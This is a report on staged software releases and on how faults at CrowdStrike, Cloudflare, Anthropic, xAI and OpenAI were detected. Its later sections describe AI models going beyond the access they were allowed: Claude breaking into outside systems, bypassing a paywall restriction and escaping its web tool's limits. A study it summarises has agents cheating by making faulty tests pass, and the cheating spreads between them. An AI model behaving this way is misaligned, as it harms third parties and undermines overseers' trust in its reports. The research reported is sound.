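CrowdStrike said it trusted the July 19 file partly because earlier releases had succeeded. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so they were no evidence about it. Google's region-by-region rollout and Cloudflare's earlier uses of its kill switch also gave false reassurance, because they had not run the code that later failed.

The rule of three does not help here either, because a million uneventful runs that never reach the faulty instructions provide no evidence of how often those instructions fail. Engineers should therefore record how often the changed part has run. If the warmer assistant has a new instruction for users who mention a death in the family, and three canary users mention one, the canary has tested that instruction three times, however many conversations it covered.

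### When two versions are the hazard

Running two versions side by side normally limits damage, but at Knight it caused the damage because the two versions interpreted the same marker differently. The engineers could make a similar mistake if "tone 2" meant "brief" to the curt assistant and "affectionate" to the warm one. They can avoid it by never reusing the name of an old setting and by checking which version each server is running. They should also test the old version with current settings before relying on a rollback.

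Knight's losses also show that a small share of traffic can still cause large losses. Each misrouted order led, on average, to about 19,000 trades and a $2.2 million loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. An AI agent that can repeat a payment could multiply losses in the same way, so its developer needs an automatic cap on total payments as well as a small canary group.

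Differences between versions can also limit an outage. Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its request-handling software when both outages happened. The new version did not contain December's error, so customers already using it were unaffected by that outage.

### Speed against staging

Security firms have a serious argument for sending out some changes immediately: attackers can use any delay. Meyers (2024) told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that defenders have to act faster than their adversaries, who are getting faster. With 12 updates a day, holding each one back for two hours would leave most customers about one update behind at any time.

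This argument is weaker for the changes that caused these outages. CrowdStrike's July 19 update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and it could probably have waited an hour. In December, Cloudflare was already rolling out its urgent firewall change gradually, and the change that caused the outage only turned off an internal tool. After reviewing both of its outages, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary".

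CrowdStrike now gives customers some control over when they receive updates. Its technical documentation page *content_update_policy* divides the updates into four categories. For each, a customer can choose early access or general release, delay general release by up to 72 hours, or stay on a fixed version. Customers can also pause any category except "system critical". The page's example of a conservative policy delays three categories by 24 to 72 hours but does not delay "rapid response", which covers lists of things to allow or block. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical systems. The choice is still hard because a customer who waits is safer from a bad file but more exposed to the attack the update was meant to stop.

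Cloudflare makes more of these decisions itself. Each team sets its own waiting times and error limits. In Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, changes go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly. Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases in one week, which shows that a firm can stage its changes and still make many. However, the releases often overlapped, which Google advises against for canaries. Some changes may still skip the stages. In its 2025 plan, Cloudflare promised controlled rollouts for any configuration change sent to the network, but in its 2026 announcement it said that changes go out progressively "in most cases".

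Limiting the damage a bad file can do also makes fast updates safer. Cloudflare's software should now reject a file it cannot read and keep using the last good one. If it has no good file, it either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, depending on the service. For a bot score, letting traffic through is usually better than taking websites offline, but it would be a poor choice for the classifiers that keep hacking requests away from a powerful AI model. If those classifiers fail, the developer could send requests to the conservative model until the classifiers work again.

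### Why a small canary would probably have worked

These faults produced obvious signs almost at once:

| Incident | First signs | Time until the main fix |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Computers crashed almost immediately | 78 minutes to withdraw the file |
| Google Cloud | Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes | 40 minutes to turn off the new check |
| Cloudflare, November | An automated test found the problem about 3 minutes after the first errors | About 3 hours to restore a good file |
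| Cloudflare, December | Automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident within 3 minutes | 25 minutes to reverse the change |
| Knight Capital | 97 automatic emails mentioned Power Peg before the market opened | About 45 minutes of trading |

If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a random 1% of the computers that crashed and waited ten minutes, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Sending the file to staff computers first could have revealed the fault without harming any customers. At Knight, warning emails arrived in time, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. A canary release would have helped Knight only if somebody had been watching the results.

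In November, Cloudflare's older request-handling software kept running with the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero, so any website that blocked likely bots would have turned away real visitors. A monitor that counted only errors would have missed this fault.

Faults in AI models are usually more like the false bot scores than the crashes. Releasing a badly worded system prompt to only 1% of users would still limit how many people it affects, but engineers would have to grade the replies to notice the problem.

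## Failures at AI labs: changed behaviour that checks did not catch

On July 25, 2026, a configuration update disrupted OpenAI's login service, and some users got errors from ChatGPT, the API and Codex. According to OpenAI's incident report, the disruption came in two periods and was over within about three hours. Engineers can end such outages quickly because failed requests show up at once. A change that makes a model forgetful or hateful doesn't cause failed requests, and some AI companies have needed weeks or months to trace such a change.

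### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse in three separate ways. All three faults were in the harness, its settings or the system prompt. The company had not changed the models' weights, and customers who used the models directly through the API noticed no change. Anthropic's account gives the dates.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained about the quality. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Its tests had detected some loss of intelligence,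 but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It might have learned this from an A/B test.

The next change, on March 26, had a programming error. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model can see later why it edited a file. Anthropic also keeps recently used text in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper to process. Once a session has been idle for an hour, the cached text is gone and the whole conversation needs processing again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave an extreme example, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*: a user who returned to a session of 900,000 tokens could spend a large part of a usage limit on one message. Anthropic wanted to make this cheaper by deleting old reasoning from such sessions, but the software did the following:

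1. A user came back to a session after more than an hour.
2. The software deleted all the reasoning except the latest block, as Anthropic intended.
3. It then repeated the deletion on every later turn, when it should have stopped after one.
4. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and the reasoning behind the current job disappeared too.

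Claude kept working with less and less record of what it had been trying to do. Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also meant that the cached text no longer matched the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits faster. The change was meant to reduce processing but probably increased it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10, 15 days after the change.

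The last change came with the launch of Opus 4.7 on April 16. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance. But while investigating the other complaints, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time, a method called *ablation*. In one evaluation, they found that the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line, which had also affected Sonnet 4.6, on April 20.

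A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the models solved about half the tasks and 3% means three percentage points, an A/B test would need about 4,400 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces that number, but a test with a few hundred tasks would still probably miss the drop. Because the drop appeared in two models, it is less likely to be a chance result from running many evaluations.

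### Why three faults looked like one general decline

A programmer who used Claude Code that spring with the effort set to high by hand, and who never left a session idle, would have seen it work normally until April 16. Another who kept the default effort and returned to the same session after lunch every day would have seen it get worse on March 4 and again on March 26, improve somewhat on April 7, recover on April 10 and get worse again on April 16. If Anthropic had put both programmers' complaints on one chart, it would have seen a vague decline with no clear beginning.

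Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its own evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. InfoQ describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away. This is consistent with a loss of reasoning, although Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit. Complaints also under-represent users who run automated pipelines. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices worse answers immediately, while the damage in a pipeline may not appear until several tasks later.

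Some users felt that the company had dismissed their complaints. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the technical causes. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". One user reported finding the word limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and wrote a script that counteracted them. InfoQ treats the better output that followed as evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's before-and-after impression is weak evidence.

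Complaints are much more useful if each one records the version and settings that produced it. Engineers can then compare complaint rates between people on medium effort and people on high effort, whatever the date. When users said in the autumn of 2025 that Codex was getting worse, OpenAI changed its feedback command to link each report to the group of machines and the hardware that had served the user, according to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*.

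### How experiments can hide a fault

Two unrelated experiments made the caching fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic was testing a change to message queues on its internal servers. It had also changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers could therefore test the public build without seeing the fault.

If the display change hid the fault at random in nine out of ten old sessions, an engineer who reopened ten of them would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If the outcome depended instead on the settings of the engineer's own machine, reopening more sessions would give the same result each time.

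Many staff were also using a different build, meant for trying out new features. Their daily work served as a canary release of that build, so it gave limited evidence about the one customers had. The engineers with the warmer assistant could make the same mistake if their colleagues are also testing a search tool that looks up factual claims before the assistant answers. Staff who have both changes will seldom see the assistant agree with a false claim, because the search results correct it. Customers who get the warmer assistant without the search tool will see this more often.

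Apidog says that OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags from Codex during its investigation. Sixty on/off flags allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, which is too many to test. Most flags don't affect each other, but even testing every pair would mean checking 1,770 of them.

A partial remedy is to assign users to each experiment separately and at random, so that every combination contains some of them. Engineers can then check whether the candidate does worse only where another experiment is off. This works for common combinations, but with three million users and two experiments at 1% each, only about 300 people get both changes, too few to reveal a fault unless it is frequent. Removing old flags and having staff use the public build are cruder measures, but they reduce the number of combinations to test.

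### What Anthropic changed in Claude Code

Anthropic promised several reforms in April 2026:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to the tool's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of each line.
- A prompt change meant for one model will reach only that model.
- Any change that might cost intelligence will get a waiting period, wider evaluations and a gradual rollout.
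- The company's automated code reviewer will be able to read related code from other repositories.

Anthropic based its last promise on an experiment in which it gave the faulty code changes to its review tool again, along with the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the caching error and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one error, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the newer model raises on sound code.

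A gradual rollout alone would not have caught the caching fault. With the change on 1% of users, the company would have received about 1% as many complaints about forgetfulness, and it had trouble recognising the pattern even when everyone had the change. It would also have needed a measure that the fault directly affected, such as cache misses per session, which the servers can count without anyone reading a conversation. In resumed sessions, this figure should have been clearly higher for the candidate group than for the control group.

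### The serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar failure seven months earlier, when three faults in the systems that run its models overlapped. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the earliest to August 5, when some requests to Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context and got worse answers. At first, about 0.8% of the model's requests were misrouted. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later.

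These shares understate how many people were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, the next would probably go there too, which concentrated the bad answers on the same people. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon or Google were hardly affected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

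On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

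The remaining fault was in the fast approximate search that the servers used to find the most probable candidates for the next token. The search was supposed to be inaccurate only about unlikely tokens, but at certain batch sizes it dropped the most likely one. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem that also happened to hide the search error. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the original cause. Responses from Claude Haiku 3.5 then got worse, and probably some from Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 did too.

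Engineers had difficulty confirming this fault because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on a debugging tool could change the result. On September 9, Anthropic told customers in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two faults. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

### Why the evaluations missed the serving faults

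Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety tests and speed measurements, tries some requests by hand, and releases a change to a small canary group first, according to its full account. It did not skip these checks. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if a stray Thai word broke the code and Claude then noticed and repaired the error, a coding test that marks only the finished program would record a success, even though a programmer who watched it happen would think less of the tool.

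Averages also hid the routing fault. Suppose a misrouted request had a 30% chance of a good answer and any other request had a 50% chance. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate of good answers would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and engineers comparing two weeks would need about 1.5 million graded replies from each week to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, they would have needed about 3,800 from each week. If they had recorded which group of servers produced each reply and compared the groups directly, about 100 graded replies from each group would have been enough.

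Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those users have not sent in as feedback, so they often could not examine the replies people were complaining about. Loosening these limits would speed up repairs but seriously weaken users' privacy. Feedback buttons partly solve this because users choose to share the conversation, but many people who get a bad answer will never press one.

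The company also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes. Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the load balancing change, but engineers did not immediately see the link because such changes were routine.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and running them continuously on the live service. It also replaced the approximate search with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought the real problem was an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Such a test could have caught the faulty search only if it had used one of the batch sizes that caused the error. These changes did not prevent the Claude Code faults of 2026, when evaluations again missed problems that users had noticed. Those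 faults were in the coding tool, which evaluations of the servers would not have covered.

### Grok's changed instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. On May 14, 2025, it began answering unrelated questions with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. Users spotted the replies, and the bot seemed normal the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide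 Claims* notes that xAI had already acknowledged one earlier unauthorised change that led to contentious replies.

A canary stage offers little protection here, because an employee who can avoid the review can probably avoid the canary too. The release system has to block a new prompt until a second person has approved it. xAI promised additional checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine every change.

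Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and this time xAI did not blame an unauthorised change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the bot. The update restored discontinued instructions about how to interpret users' posts, and Grok became prone to echoing extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. In its apology, reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault and thanked the X users whose feedback had helped identify the problem.

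xAI's promises in May did not clearly cover instructions that another program adds to the system prompt. A reviewer who reads only the prompt file can miss these instructions, as can a member of the public who reads the published copy. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced after May. xAI repaired the fault by deleting the old code, which Knight Capital had failed to do with Power Peg. As a further safeguard, the engineers with the warmer assistant could log the complete text that reaches the model and have software flag any difference from the approved version.

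People noticed both Grok faults within a day, far sooner than they noticed Anthropic's. Grok's replies were shocking and public, whereas a programmer whose private session goes badly has nothing to compare it with.

### Gradual changes

Some changes in behaviour do not come from a single release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins frequently in their answers. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that its tone was too familiar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but nobody was alarmed at that level.

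The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke the figures down by users' chosen personality. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per reply with that personality as without it. The company traced the habit to a reward used in training and withdrew the personality that month. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Staff noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

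Goblins are harmless, but a more dangerous habit, such as flattery, could also build up over several updates. Developers can guard against this by comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.

In 2025, users complained that Codex was gradually getting worse. On October 31, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI's team had found a mixture of shifts in behaviour and smaller problems, but no large fault that would explain a consistent decline. The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, a user, describes tracing a problem to a security measure that first shipped on October 1 and ran whenever the program started. johnzfitch reported the problem, with a way to reproduce it, on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day. The fault may account for only a few of the complaints,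 but it stayed in place for months despite a careful investigation.

### Audits that gave no warning

By the summer of 2026, checks had missed behaviour more serious than bad answers. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic admits in its September assessment that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target such behaviour. One is a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, so a well-behaved model leaves it unsolved.

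In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. Some involved US government agency websites, and Anthropic notified those agencies.

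Limiting an agent to staff use does not limit whom it can harm, because even a small group of users can send it to any number of websites. The people who ran the websites in these cases had not agreed to take part in a test. Finding the cases through staff use might still count as a success for an early canary stage.

### How the failures came to light

The table counts days from each change's release and includes, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. If a company gave no detection date, the table uses the closest equivalent in the company's account.

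| What changed | Was it staged? | First signal | Time to detection | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Internal tests; no staging reported | User complaints | "Soon after" release | 34 days |
| Claude Code: caching fault | Staff use; no staging reported | User complaints | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limits | Internal tests; no staging reported | A wider evaluation | Within 4 days | 4 days |
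| Claude: misrouted requests | Canary group is the usual practice | User complaints | Investigation began in late August, about 3 weeks on | 30 days to first fix, 44 to finish |
| Claude: wrong TPU configuration | Canary group is the usual practice | User complaints | Within 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude: faulty token search | Canary group is the usual practice | Effects seen on Haiku 3.5 | Within 10 days | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
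| Grok: prompt change, May 2025 | No; the change avoided review | Posts by users | Same day | By the next day |
| Grok: revived instructions, July 2025 | None reported | Posts by users | Under 16 hours | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o: flattering update | A/B test, then a two-day rollout | Testers' doubts before launch | 3 days | Rollback began after 4 days, took about 1 more |
| GPT-5.1 and later: goblins | Not reported | User complaints | Same month; cause found about 4 months on | About 4 months, then back in GPT-5.5 |
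| Codex: start-up fault | Not reported | One user's investigation | 99 days | 100 days |

Users gave the first warning in most of these cases, but the table probably overstates how often that happens, because companies have most reason to publish an account of a failure when customers have already complained in public. They rarely publish one for a fault that a monitor catches in the first hour of a canary release, and faults that nobody notices go unreported.

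For the same reason, the table cannot show how often the checks work. Suppose 20 of the changes a company makes in a year are harmful. Whether its checks stop 10 or 19 of them, outsiders hear only about those that got through. The company can measure this privately by planting known faults in some candidates, without telling the people who run the checks, and counting how many the checks catch.

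## Whether results from a small release hold for everyone

Suppose the company tries the warmer assistant on 30,000 volunteers for ten days and finds about six harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. The rate will be the same when all three million users have the assistant if nothing changes about who uses it, what they use it for, how long they have had it, or their surroundings, including how many other people have it.

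To state this formally, sort the conversations into groups, each combining a kind of user with a kind of task. Then

R(canary) = Σ_g c_g × r_g(t₁, s₁)

R(full) = Σ_g w_g × r_g(t₂, s₂)

Here c_g and w_g are group g's shares of conversations in the canary and after full release. The group's harm rate, r_g, may depend on how long people have had the candidate (t) and on the share of users who have it (s). In the canary, t₁ is at most ten days and s₁ is 1%. After full release, t₂ could be a year and s₂ is 100%. The two overall harm rates are equal if every c_g equals w_g and the changes in t and s make no difference. Otherwise, they match only if the errors happen to cancel.

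### When volunteers differ from other users

A large random canary gets the shares of users about right without any effort. A canary of volunteers may not. Suppose people in serious distress rarely sign up for trials:

| Group | Share of all users | Share of volunteers | Harms per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In serious distress | 2% | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everyone else | 98% | 99.8% | 5 |

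If everyone talks to the assistant equally often, the canary rate is 0.002 × 500 + 0.998 × 5, or about 6 per 100,000. The rate after full release is 0.02 × 500 + 0.98 × 5, or 14.9. The canary understates the harm by a factor of 2.5, even though it gives the right rate for each group.

The engineers can correct this by *reweighting*, which means counting each volunteer as the number of similar users they represent. Of the 60,000 users in distress, 60 volunteered, so each counts as 1,000 people. Each of the other volunteers counts as about 98. With these weights, the canary gives the right figure of 14.9. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) recommends weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection when the results should apply to the whole population that the participants came from.

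Reweighting corrects the bias but doesn't add data. If each volunteer has one conversation a day, the canary includes 600 conversations with people in distress, with about three harms. Three harms are consistent with an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reweighted rate could be from about 7 to 34 per 100,000. All three harms might also involve the same person.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the trial. Suppose the trial is open only to adults, and teenagers have 1% of all conversations. The canary results would be the same whether the assistant harmed none of the teenagers or all of them, so the overall rate of harm could be more than 1,000 per 100,000 conversations. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary A/B tests, which can miss anyone who doesn't use the service while the test is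 running.

Reweighting also fails if nobody has recorded the trait that matters. The company may know each user's country and subscription but not who is in distress, and adjusting for country would leave the estimate near 6. Even recording the trait may not be enough, because distressed people who volunteer may be more resilient than those who don't. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) gives a procedure for deciding whether an experimental result can carry over to another population and which measurements that would require. Researchers first draw a diagram of what they know about how the two populations differ. The answer depends on the diagram being right, and researchers have to judge what belongs in it.

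### When a new version changes what people ask

Even with representative users, the mix of tasks can change because people adjust their requests to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. For difficult ones, such as an email raising a concern about the team's direction, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine emails are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder requests. Difficult requests make up eight-ninths of second requests to the new model and one-ninth of those to the old model.

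On second requests, the new model therefore succeeds 72.2% of the time and the old one 83.3%. The better model appears 11.1 points worse. Li splits such a gap into two parts:

difference in a live test = difference on the old model's requests + effect of the changed mix

In the example, the new model gains 4.4 points on the old mix and loses 15.6 because its mix is harder. A developer who saw only the total might reject it. A developer could also wrongly accept a model that raised its score by steering users towards easy tasks. Li recommends reporting results separately for each important kind of request.

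A short canary may end before users have adapted to the new model. People who learned that the curt assistant didn't comfort them may take weeks to discover that the warmer one does, so the riskiest conversations could be rare during the canary and common later. Li warns that replay also misses this shift towards risky prompts, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Effects that fade or grow

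Users' reactions to a change can also shift as they get used to it. A *novelty effect* is a response that fades as the change becomes familiar, and a *primacy effect* is one that grows as people learn to use it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page in which a button for the Mail app replaced one for Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one beside it by 27%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people clicked the button expecting Outlook.com, then tried the next one to see whether anything worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users.

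Such cases may be exceptions. At a workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues, 26 experts agreed that a change that helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as after two months. But these tests measured business outcomes, such as how often people return, and companies rarely run long tests of ordinary changes. The experts also said that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

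The effects of flattery may be more like those of clickbait than those of a new button. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the one the engineers need. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

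In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People became sadder about ending conversations with every version, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. A one-week A/B test of a relationship-seeking assistant would probably overstate how much people will like it and understate how attached they will become.

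People also grow less cautious with AI agents over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and give it more freedom as they gain experience. A mistake that a new user would stop in the first week of a canary release might go through a few months later.

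Google developed a way to separate these learned changes from the direct effect of a version. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, ran tests for about three months, then gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from the groups' earlier experience. The researchers also tracked the change during a test by comparing people who had used the new version for months with people who received it for a single day. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. The engineers could use the same method to test whether months with the warmer assistant leave people more dependent on any assistant.

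A test can also mislead if unhappy users leave, because averages then cover only those who stayed. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) simulates a change that looked good in its first week and had almost no long-term effect on the users who stayed. The change still harmed the business because it drove other users away.

### Dangers that depend on how many people have the model

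Some people look for ways around a model's safeguards, and they have more reason to try once the model is widely available. Even if their motivation stayed the same, a canary would contain too few of them to be likely to find a method that works. Suppose a model has three million users, one in 10,000 tries, and each who tries has a 1% chance of success. A canary with 1% of the users contains about three such people, and the chance that any of them succeeds is 3% (1 − 0.99³). After full release there are 300, and the chance is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A single finder can publish the method and let people with no skill use it. The misuse rate could then rise within days, even among users who had seemed harmless during the canary. Researchers outside the developer do find such methods, as a team at Amazon did with Claude Fable 5.

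Other harms come from many people getting the same answer. If the assistant recommends one quiet beach, a canary might send 20 people there, who would be pleased with the advice. A full release would send 2,000, and the advice would be bad because the beach would be crowded.

Groups of AI agents can also behave differently as they grow. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same word. Given the choice between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent tended to pick "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For most pairs of words, groups became more predictable as they grew, until they always chose the same word, which in one case took about 10,000 agents. The researchers mostly simulated the groups from recorded probabilities,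 and a word game is very different from real work. Still, tests of one agent, or of four, would have predicted the wrong result for larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the pull of the majority opinion stayed the same or grew slightly as groups went from 20 agents to 500.

### When one version affects the other

Comparing two versions assumes that each person's results depend only on the version they have. *Interference* occurs when those results also depend on the version someone else has. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a weakness of A/B tests on social networks, where a change for one person also affects their friends.

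In a hypothetical office, AI assistants help teams write shared documents. If every assistant ran the stable version, 2% of sections would contain a false claim, compared with 10% if every assistant ran the candidate. In mixed teams, the stable version would repeat some of the candidate's errors, raising its rate to 5%, while the candidate would have cleaner text to work from, lowering its rate to 8%. An A/B test in these teams would show a difference of three percentage points, but switching everyone from the stable version to the candidate would raise the rate by eight.

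Interference can also exaggerate a difference. If the candidate books scarce medical appointments faster, its users get more of them and the stable version's users get fewer. That advantage disappears once everyone has the candidate.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that share files are especially open to interference. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counted once per round worked) from six commercial models. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

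Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Vaid then varied what the record contained:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
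| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record earlier in the conversation | 32% |

The last row shows that agents sometimes cheated without any example to copy. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating also fell when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with 39% cheating on the new problem, close to the 32% without exposure.

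Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

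The effect also depends on the model. When the record contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so no company's models reliably avoid copying them.

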